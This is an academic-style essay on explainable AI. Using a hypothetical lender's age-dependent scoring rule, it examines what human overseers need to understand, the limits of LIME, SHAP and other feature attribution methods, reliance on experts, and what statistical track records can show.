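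Both studies rely partly on self-ratings, so they are better evidence that people lower their ratings of their own understanding than of exactly how little they understood. But the practical lesson is fairly secure, because the ratings fell when people had to use their supposed understanding. A survey taken straight after an explanation would have recorded only the higher rating.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett extended this concern to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: summarizing the literature, standing in for human participants or other sources of data, analysing large datasets, and judging other researchers' work. In each role, they argue, scientists may believe they understand more than they do. A researcher may mistake an AI system's accurate predictions for her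 own grasp of why something happens. She may think she is exploring every plausible hypothesis when she is exploring only those that can be tested with AI tools. She may also treat the tools as neutral, though they reflect their makers' choices and the data used to build them. If a whole field adopts the same tools, fewer researchers will be using other methods that could expose these mistakes.

Messeri and Crockett based their argument on earlier research in psychology and the social study of science, and did not run an experiment on working scientists. Rozenblit and Keil's design would suit such an experiment. Researchers could rate their understanding of a result they had obtained with AI, predict what would happen under changed conditions, and then rate their understanding again. A drop in their ratings would support the argument, particularly if ratings dropped less among researchers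 who had reached similar results without AI.

### Objections to the ability view

The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that being able to do things with a system is "more plausibly a consequence of interpretability" than what interpretability consists of. Speith and colleagues note that the same objection applies to understanding. Someone who has lost the power of speech may understand a system but be unable to explain it. Kelp imagines an omniscient being who never draws an inference or makes a prediction, yet seems to understand everything.

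Kelp's example is weaker than it looks, because the omniscient being may have abilities that it never uses, just as a person who never drives may still be able to drive. If Kelp means that the being lacks the abilities, defenders of the ability view can deny that it understands, since they never accepted that knowing every truth is sufficient for understanding. The speechless person is a more serious problem for the view as a definition. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful way to specify and measure understanding, and do not claim to have defined it. This seems a reasonable position for a regulator too, because an overseer whose understanding never shows in anything she does cannot stop a bad decision.

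The objection still matters for the choice of test. Hills requires people to be able to explain the matter in their own words, but Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, argues that people can understand something without being able to say what they understand. He cites Alison Gopnik's experiments with a machine that plays music when certain blocks are placed on it. Children as young as two or three could work out which blocks made it play, and whether shape, colour or size was responsible. Grimm thinks they understand something about the machine even if they cannot state their reasons. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, similarly discusses specialists who have learned to see tumours in X-rays. He counts their skill as understanding because they can control how they use it, even if they cannot set out their method. An essay question may therefore fail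 people who would be good at stopping faulty outputs, but it tests an ability that overseers need if their job includes giving applicants reasons.

Other critics doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing a traffic light is red involves an ability, since the person must be able to get the colour right if it changes. Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", and thinks scientists use them whenever they test explanations and reject the poor ones. If these critics are right, the ability view may not be a real alternative to the view that understanding is knowledge. But this would make little difference to a regulator, because a person who knows what the lender's decisions depend on should also be able to predict them.

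Somebody could also pass the test with a lookup table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by finding each reply in an enormous stored list, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Suppose Eli has memorized the lender's decisions on thousands of past applicants without noticing any pattern. He might do as well as Dana on the eight cases if his list includes them. The examiner can tell them apart by changing the system. If the lender raises the pass mark from 4 to 5, Dana can work out that applicant 7 will now be refused, but Eli can't, because his list contains only outcomes, not scores. A larger table could include this change too, so no finite test rules out every possible table. But the examiner only needs to rule out tables that a person could memorize, and a system with many inputs has far too many combinations for that.

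Rehearsal is a more likely problem. If the lender's trainers get the questions, officers can memorise the answers without understanding them. Speith and colleagues recommend asking people to reformulate explanations and to make predictions about a range of altered cases. They also warn that companies may have an interest in giving misleading explanations that make people overconfident. The regulator should therefore write the questions, or at least choose them after the training has finished. Practising on the same *kinds* of case is harmless as long as the test includes the kinds that officers will meet at work, and it is how most people learn.

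### A requirement that a regulator can check

The ability view lets a regulator replace "properly understand" with a task. For the lender, a rule could let an officer review refusals only after passing two tests. The officer would have to predict the outcomes of 20 unfamiliar applications, getting at least 18 right, and find the errors that the examiner had planted in another set of files. Someone who tossed a coin for each prediction would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. Carl would fail if at least three of the applications depended on the age clause.

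The regulator would still have to choose abilities that serve the rule's purpose. An overseer who has to notice unusual failures gains little from being able to predict a system's ordinary outputs, so her test should include unusual failures. Speith and colleagues make a similar distinction in the hiring case. April needs to assess one decision, but an auditor who certifies the system as fair must also predict that its future decisions will stay fair. The rule should also require a new test whenever the lender changes the system substantially, because an officer's understanding could then be out of date.

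The regulator could also check whether people can meet the requirement at all by trying the test on a group of officers before making it compulsory. If hardly any of them pass after good training, the regulator can ask the lender for a simpler system or give the officers a narrower job. Lowering the pass mark until most of them pass would leave applicants with reviewers who cannot predict the decisions they review.

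## Whether a simplified explanation can give understanding

An overseer can use an explanation of a large neural network only if it is much simpler than the network, and such an explanation will often be false in places. Whether it can still help her understand the network depends on whether understanding is factive, meaning it requires truth.

### Useful falsehoods

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig holds that someone who understands a subject can be wrong about minor details, but all her central beliefs about it must be true. Under a stricter requirement, almost nobody would understand anything, since even experts are wrong about something.

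Elgin thinks central beliefs can be false as well. A child who believes that humans descended from apes is, strictly speaking, wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not quite an ape. But she has a better grasp of evolution than a child who thinks humans did not evolve. Copernicus was wrong that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but his theory was still a major advance in understanding the planets.

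Physicists even use falsehoods on purpose. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas (*R* is a constant). It treats molecules as tiny spheres that do not attract each other. No such gas exists, yet students who learn the law seem to understand real gases better. Pritchard replies that students need not believe anything false, because competent scientists know that the law is an idealization, a deliberate simplification. A scientist who took it literally would have a defective understanding of gases. Elgin readily grants that people can use the law without believing it.

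Michael Strevens explains why this kind of falsehood can be harmless. In a thin gas, the attraction between molecules makes almost no difference to the pressure, and physicists who set it to zero are in effect telling their readers to ignore it. In a dense gas, setting it to zero would be a mistake. Kvanvig's view leaves open which beliefs are central, and Strevens's explanation suggests that a belief could be peripheral when its falsehood makes no difference to what someone is trying to explain.

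Philosophers insist on truth more firmly for understanding-why. In Pritchard's house fire example, someone who wrongly blames an arsonist does not understand why the house burned down. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Andrés Páez doubts that understanding-why always requires truth. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. But the errors in Newtonian physics are far too small to matter for a bridge, whereas the arson theory gets the cause wrong.

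### How LIME works

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the most widely used methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It treats the model as a black box and needs only its outputs:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by changing the applicant's income.
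2. Run the real model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to these outputs.
5. Present the weights in the simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME explains a case *x* by choosing the simple model *g* that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the real model, and π measures how close each copy is to *x*. The first term, *L*, is the mismatch between *f* and *g*. LIME squares the difference between their outputs on each copy, multiplies it by the copy's closeness, and adds up the results. The second term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity, which can be a limit on how many inputs *g* may use.

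LIME can expose bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation of one result listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" had appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always in posts about atheism. A developer who sees this can tell that the program will probably fail on other texts.

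### Explaining Ana's refusal with LIME

Suppose the lender uses LIME to explain Ana's score of 2. LIME creates 18 imaginary applicants who earn €30,000, €40,000 or €50,000, have zero, one or two missed payments, and are either 21 or 23. For simplicity, suppose it weights them all equally. All of them are under 25, so the real rule gives each a score of 2*I* − 6*M*, and LIME recovers this formula exactly. Its explanation is that each missed payment lowers the score by six points and age has no effect.

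Now suppose the imaginary applicants are 23 or 27 instead. A missed payment costs the younger ones six points and the older ones three. A weighted sum can contain only one figure for missed payments, so the best fit is the average, 4.5. The sum also gives everyone aged 25 or over an extra three points:

*g* = 2*I* − 4.5*M* − 1.5 (+ 3 if aged 25 or over)

| | Real rule | LIME, ages 21 and 23 | LIME, ages 23 and 27 |
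|---|---|---|---|
| Points Ana loses for her missed payment | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Points Ana would gain by being 25 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Points a 23-year-old with no missed payments would gain by being 25 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first explanation would mislead Ana about whether to wait until she is 25. The second gets this right, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the lender penalizes young people with clean records.

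The other settings also affect the explanation. If the 27-year-olds count half as much because they are less like Ana, the drop in score attributed to a missed payment rises from 4.5 to 5. And if the lender limits the explanation to two inputs, age is left out even when half the sample is 27, because it accounts for slightly less of the variation in scores than income does.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a simple model may not be faithful where the real one is very irregular. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. But here the first explanation fits all 18 copies perfectly, so this check would not reveal that the explanation is wrong about 25-year-olds.

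### Rationalization or idealization

Critics object that methods like LIME rationalize a decision rather than explain it. The simplified model *g* performs a different calculation from the original model *f* and sometimes gives different answers. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes such explanations as "approximations of what a system outputs" and denies that they show how the system reasons. Boris Babic and colleagues argue that people who rely on them get only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand.

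The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that LIME calculates differently from the real model and is sometimes wrong, but argues that it can still give significant understanding. Many good scientific models, including the ideal gas law, also misdescribe their subjects. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. It is useful because it leaves out everything except the long-term benefit of returning favours. Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications can help in the same ways, by making a model simple enough to follow, showing which inputs make no important difference, and drawing attention to the patterns people care about.

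Fleisher recognizes that a simple model can also be wrong. He thinks people should judge LIME's explanations as they judge scientific models, partly by how well they predict, and he concedes that many current explanations may not be well supported. He concludes that nothing rules out understanding in principle. The newsgroup example supports him, since a developer can learn something true and important from a rough approximation.

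Ana's case is harder for him. An idealization can show what makes no difference only if its users recognize it as an idealization. A physicist who sees molecular attraction set to zero knows this works for thin gases and fails for dense ones, but Ana sees a zero beside "age" and has no reason to think it applies only to people under 25. Physicists also had grounds for thinking that attraction hardly matters in a thin gas, whereas LIME gave age a weight of zero because none of its imaginary applicants was 25 or older.

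Páez draws a similar lesson from work by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who hold that the user of an approximation must know where it is reliable and "where it breaks down", or it may mislead her. The lender could tell Ana in her letter that the explanation covers only applicants under 25. This would stop her from drawing a false conclusion, though she still wouldn't know what would happen at 25. If the model is opaque, the lender may not know where the approximation fails unless it has tested for this.

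### Páez's case for approximate models

Páez goes further than Fleisher and argues that people *need* approximate models to understand an opaque system. A traditional scientific explanation must be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true causal account of a neural network's decision by tracing it through millions of interdependent values. But people also learn from things that are not literally accurate. A subway map distorts distances and still helps passengers understand the network, as long as it gets the lines and stations right. He adds that answering what-if questions about one decision requires some grasp of the model as a whole, which an approximate model can supply.

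The last step seems right for an overseer who faces many different cases, but it is less convincing for a single question, because the lender can change Ana's age to 25, rerun the model and tell her the result. Páez regards changing inputs in this way as a weak basis for generalizing, but Ana may not need to generalize.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes replacing the label "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". Researchers apply the word "explanation" to such things as sets of rules, decision trees and typical examples, and he doubts that any definition could cover them all. His main opponents, Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. On their view, a complete list of a network's connection strengths, together with the input, explains the output because the output can be deduced from them. Páez replies that such a list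 contains only particular facts about one artefact and no general laws, and that nobody can verify the values inside the network.

The reply about verification is weak, since a developer with access to a trained network can read its values directly. Erasmus and colleagues may well be right that the list is an explanation. But it would be useless to an overseer, which supports Páez's view that designers should aim for understanding and test whether people have it. He cites an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Changing the label would not settle which of these abilities a regulator should require.

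### The limits of feature attribution

LIME is a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, the main alternative, uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between a case's output and a baseline, such as the average output, among the inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes a related method for choosing the reasons lenders give for refusing applicants. The method compares the applicant with people who passed, replaces their details with the applicant's one group of details at a time, and averages the effects over every possible order of replacement.

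Suppose the lender compares Ana with a 30-year-old who earns the same, has no missed payments and scores 8. If the lender changes the age to Ana's first, the score stays at 8, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by six points. If it adds the missed payment first, the score falls by three points, and changing the age lowers it by another three. Averaged over the two orders, the missed payment accounts for 4.5 of the six points she is behind, and her age for 1.5. But age accounts for the whole difference if she is compared with a 30-year-old with one missed payment, who also passes, and for none of it if she is compared with a 23-year-old who has no missed payments. Averaging over many comparisons makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the lender still has to decide whom to include.

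These methods can fail more badly on complex models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's trained values with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned, and in a separate test they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their highlighted images hardly changed when the values became random, which means they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided BackProp also passed on specially designed tasks. It did not dispute the principle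 that an explanation of a model must depend on the model.

A mathematical result applies to SHAP and to a similar method called Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered methods with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if the inputs do not interact, each must get the number it would get on its own. They proved that for any such method, two models can give an input the same number and yet behave in opposite ways near the case in question. Raising an applicant's income might help her under one model and hurt her under the other. If someone uses only these numbers to test for a certain behaviour, then in the worst case

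sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

The theorem covers flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, but it does not show that every attribution is wrong. Most attribution methods give the right answer for a purely linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of them, both at showing which way to change an input and at showing whether it mattered. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. Asking a precise question and running the model many times was more reliable. In one example with ten inputs,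 about 20,000 runs were enough to detect the model's sensitivity to them with more than 90 percent success and no false alarms.

Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. They then compared six methods on a network that predicted reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs tended to run in opposite directions in several cases. The conflicts were generally stronger on a set of German credit data.

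Newer work has not removed the problem:

- In a study of credit-risk models, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's first choice came eleventh under SHAP.
- *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when exact ages are replaced by age bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 percent of cases. But in 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP figure for age changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same.
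- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved, with a computer-checked proof, that when inputs are strongly related, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. Two equally good models might rely on income and savings to different degrees, for example, so a ranking that is faithful to one will be wrong about the other.

Disagreement between methods can still be a useful warning. *XALIGN* (2026) displays the results of several methods together. On credit data, three gave the same direction for age's effect for the youngest applicants, but one showed almost no effect at other ages. A loan officer who sees this knows not to rely on any single figure for older applicants. The lender's age clause combines two risk factors, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that linear approximations are less faithful for minority groups where several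 risk factors combine. Borrowers like Ana may therefore need such warnings most.

### When a simplification is good enough

A simplified explanation is adequate for an understanding requirement when the details it omits cannot change the answer to the question the requirement is meant to settle. Kvanvig and Elgin could probably both accept this. Kvanvig could call the omitted details peripheral, and Elgin could call the simplification "true enough", her phrase for a model whose errors do not matter for the purpose at hand.

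Whether an explanation meets the condition depends on the question it is used to answer. If the question is whether Ana would get the loan at 25, the LIME explanation based on ages 21 and 23 fails, and the one based on ages 23 and 27 passes. If an auditor asks whether the lender takes points from young people with clean records, the first passes and the second fails. The newsgroup explanation passes for a developer who wants to know whether the program relies on irrelevant words, however crude it is otherwise.

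A simplification can also be true. The lender could write to Ana, "We refuse everyone under 25 who earns less than €50,000 and has missed a payment." This is strictly true, because such an applicant always scores below 4. It leaves out the points system and all older applicants, neither of which could change the fact that she was refused. To tell her whether she would succeed at 25, the lender would have to add a sentence.

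Researchers call an explanation sufficient if the facts it mentions determine the output, whatever the rest of the input is. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines when exact explanations of this kind exist for data such as graphs and strings of text, and finds that sometimes they don't. It proposes three statistics that measure how far a task is from having such an explanation. A regulator could use such measures to decide whether to require an exact explanation or set a permitted error rate.

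For a large model, testing alone cannot prove that an omission never matters. But the lender can search for counterexamples by varying the omitted inputs, especially near the pass mark and at ages where the rule might change. The lender should have to do this, since Ana cannot run the model. If every simplification fails, the lender can still run the model with her age set to 25 and tell her the result. This counterfactual explanation could help her decide whether to wait, even if neither she nor the lender understood how the model worked.

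## Relying on experts or on a track record instead of understanding

People depend on many things they don't understand. They rely on experts who do, or on evidence that the things usually work. A requirement that humans understand AI is hard to justify if either kind of reliance would serve its purpose just as well.

### Relying on people who understand

Patients trust their doctors and companies trust their auditors, usually without following all the reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of such trusted people. Roughly, someone is an epistemic authority for Ana on a subject if they are much better placed than she is to know about it, able and prepared to help her, and she correctly believes this. A debt adviser who knows the scoring rule fits the definition. If the adviser tells Ana to apply again at 25, she can do so and get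 the loan.

Ana would then know something true without understanding much, like the child who hears about the faulty wiring from the fire chief. That is enough to decide when to apply, if she picks the right adviser. The lender's staff know the rule best, but they may not want to draw attention to the age clause. An adviser who has only read Ana's letter knows no more about the rule than she does. So a right to have a qualified person examine the rule might help her more than a longer letter.

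### Understanding spread across an organisation

Large systems often have no single expert who could play this part. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify an arthritis drug as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Physicians and chemists were closely involved in developing it but had little or no idea how its key features worked. Dividing work like this is normal. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, notes that engineers build software in modules so that people can work on one level without knowing how the others work inside.

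Suppose the lender divides its scoring rule among three employees. Farah knows the points for income and the pass mark, Goran knows the deduction for applicants aged 25 or over, and Hana knows the deduction for younger ones. They can work out whether Ana would get the loan at 25 only by combining what they know. She would get it, because her 8 points for income minus the 3-point deduction for her age leave 5, which is above the pass mark. On one view, the group understands the rule because it can do what a person who understood the rule could do. On another, a group understands only what most or all of its members understand, so this group doesn't understand the rule.

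A serious objection supports the second view. Grasping seems to be something that minds do, and a group has no mind besides those of its members. An office could score every applicant correctly by having each clerk copy a number from a card and pass it on, and having the last clerk add the numbers up, even if nobody there grasped anything about lending. The office would be doing what a computer running the formula does, and a lender doesn't come to understand its rule by owning such a computer. Farah, Goran and Hana are in a better position, because each of them grasps a part and can answer new questions about it. The objection is therefore much less convincing against a group like theirs, even though no member grasps everything.

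Kelp requires a person's knowledge of a subject to be connected, and a similar condition makes sense for groups, whose members may each know only a part. If Goran and Hana never share what they know, neither will notice that the lender takes more points from young people for the same missed payment. The lender could then discriminate by age without anyone there knowing.

A rule that an "organisation" must understand its system therefore has to say who will hold each part of the understanding, who will combine the parts, and how quickly. An inspector could test this by asking unfamiliar questions that no department can answer alone, and by repeating the test after key staff leave. A week may be soon enough to answer a complaint, but an overseer who has seconds to stop a faulty system can't consult colleagues first, so she needs the relevant understanding herself.

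Spreading the work over many people helps when a system is too big for one person, but it can't supply understanding that nobody has. One specialist may know a neural network's training data, another its code and a third its test results, and it may be that no one knows how the network gets from a particular input to its output.

### Computational reliabilism

In that situation people may have to rely on evidence that the system works. Reliabilism is the view that such evidence can justify trust without an understanding of how the system works. It grew out of Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made today's cup by luck. The drinker doesn't have to know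 how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's point that people cannot check every step of most simulations, but they argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call their view computational reliabilism, and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

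- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into a grid of cells.
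- *A history of successes and failures.* Methods that have worked tend to survive. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own, because one expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

They also add a condition that Goldman's theory lacks. A researcher who uses a method to show that a simulation is reliable must also have reasons for trusting that method. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

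High test accuracy is not enough for reliability in this sense. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and reported roughly 95 percent accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that the system gives anyone a justified belief that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories have no basis in accepted science about them. This seems right, but it makes reliabilism more demanding than it first appears, because somebody has to understand the subject well enough to see that a high score measures the wrong thing.

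In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing that its doses are right, even if the staff cannot follow the calculation. They doubt that explanation tools could provide this justification instead, because a doctor who uses one needs some reason to think its explanations are accurate, and the tool may be as opaque to her as dose-AI.

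Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that most of these tools are not themselves black boxes, and that some of their explanations are clearly correct, if limited. For instance, anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the model on the changed input. This reply helps less with linear approximations such as LIME, which got Ana's age wrong. But computational reliabilism also has an unfinished chain, so this kind of regress is hardly a reason to prefer it.

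Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a justified belief is enough for action. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the warning and are putting safety first.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) doubt that belief and action can be separated so neatly in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. A black box that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the doctor and patient cannot see these assumptions, the patient has little chance to object that her priorities differ.

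### Aspirin, scanners and the double standard

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilizes people's moods. Buijsman describes how Alex John London uses these drugs to defend opaque AI in medicine. Evidence from trials that lithium helps justifies prescribing it, and London thinks doctors should judge AI systems in the same way. He also warns that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because their theory implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

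Buijsman objects that drugs are treatments, whereas AI systems often make or support decisions. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new information.

The comparison with drugs also sets a stricter standard than many AI systems meet. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized controlled trials can show whether an algorithm is leading doctors to treat people unnecessarily. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. London's argument therefore supports opaque systems that have done well in randomized trials, but it gives little support to systems that have only been shown to be accurate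 on old data.

A related complaint is that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that medical AI should have to be more transparent than human decision-makers and doubt that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that physicians often can't fully explain MRI scanners but are still responsible for how they use them.

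The scanner is a poor comparison for a large neural network, because a hospital can call engineers who understand the scanner but may have nobody to call who understands the network. One person's ignorance matters less when a colleague can make up for it, as in the case of Farah, Goran and Hana.

Human judgment is a better comparison. A loan officer who refuses Ana can't report what happened in his brain, and he may have thought of his reasons afterwards. Buijsman replies that people who disagree still ask each other for reasons and use the answers to work out who is mistaken. If the officer says that Ana has two missed payments, she can show him that she has only one, whatever really led him to refuse her. It would be fair to expect a machine's decision to come with a reason Ana can check too. Requiring every step of its computation would go well beyond what anyone asks of the officer. But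 there is good reason to test a model more strictly than one employee, because it may repeat a mistake in every branch, not just in one officer's files.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with an opaque model, checks 3,000 of its decisions and finds no mistakes. Let *p* be the chance of a mistake in any one decision. If the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

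(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 decisions, *p* is about 1 in 1,000. If the true error rate were any higher, a record with no errors would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

| Decisions checked, with no mistakes | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 1 in 20 |
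| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

A lender that handles 100,000 applications a year could therefore have a clean record over 3,000 decisions and still make 100 mistakes a year. A single mistake among the 3,000 would raise the highest plausible error rate to about 1 in 630. Small groups leave more uncertainty. If only 60 of the tested applicants were, like Ana, under 25 with a missed payment, then even with no mistakes among them, the lender could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 20 for that group.

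Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for testing. If one failure could kill many people, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high, and three million realistic trials may be impossible to run. Understanding can sometimes provide assurance that testing can't. For example, anyone who can read the lender's original formula can check both of its lines and be sure how it will treat every applicant. For some programs, a computer-checked proof can give similar assurance.

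The calculation also depends on the model continuing to receive the same kinds of case. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly treats one postcode as a sign of serious cancer because a toxic factory stands there. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may begin to overdiagnose people who live nearby. Regular retesting might eventually reveal this, but a doctor who knew that the algorithm relied on the postcode could have anticipated the problem as soon as the factory closed.

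Using a system in a new place can have the same effect. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology gave accurate advice on cancer patients in the United States, though he notes that reports have disputed many of IBM's claims for it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but no one could tell from the American record whether the mistake was theirs or Watson's. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks that opacity in medical AI is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work on new cases.

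### Accurate predictions and unfair reasons

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether the black box problem is as important as most people think. As Buijsman explains her argument, people want to interpret AI systems in order to achieve other goals, such as justified trust or protection from discrimination, and they can often achieve these without interpreting the system. An auditor who suspects the lender's model of discriminating can study its decisions and training data, and can also submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in age to see whether the model refuses the younger ones more often.

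This is a good argument against requiring auditors to follow a model's internal calculations. It is a weaker argument against requiring understanding because, on Woodward's account of explanation, an auditor who has found out how refusals depend on age already has some understanding.

Buijsman also doubts that the substitutes will always be adequate. Software can flag an applicant as unusual, but it can't show the loan officer whether the model handled that applicant sensibly. If the officer and the model reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, a list of those facts won't show which of them is right. Buijsman concedes that knowing a model's reasons may not make people better at spotting mistakes, a question only experiments can settle.

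A model's reliability alone doesn't establish whether a reason for a decision is fair. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) compares two models that use postcodes. One predicts cancer, and people in a certain area are at higher risk because of an old toxic waste site. The other predicts reoffending, and people in the same area are more likely to be arrested because of how the police work there. Sullivan thinks a doctor could reasonably give the postcode as a reason for choosing someone for a medical trial. But if a judge refused a prisoner parole because of his postcode, the prisoner could rightly object that what matters is what he personally would do.

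The lender's age clause raises the same problem. It may predict defaults so well that dropping it would make the lender's record worse, but a good record would not show whether the clause is fair to Ana.

### Opacity or a missing link

Scientists also want to use AI models to understand the world, which takes more than trusting the outputs. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty, rather than a model's opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

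Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with coins on a checkerboard. There are two types of coin, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put with only 30 percent of its neighbours of its own type. Nothing about the model is hidden, but it showed only how segregation *could* arise, because there was no evidence that real people moved because of preferences like these. Later studies provided some, and Sullivan thinks the model can explain real segregation only to the extent that such evidence supports it.

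She also argues that hidden details can be harmless. A climate scientist can use a program that calculates factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) to understand the climate without knowing which method the program uses to calculate them. Sullivan thinks scientists can similarly learn from a neural network without knowing all its details, if they know in general terms how it works and have good evidence linking it to the world.

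Critics reply that a neural network is not much like a program that calculates a factorial. The climate scientist knows exactly what that program calculates and could check a small case by hand. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Even for images of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and no short rule gives the network's answer for each. By contrast, Schelling's rule fits in one sentence, so people can reason about what would happen if it changed. The critics allow that an opaque network can provide a weak kind of understanding, but deny that people can use it to explain why something happens while they know so little about the network.

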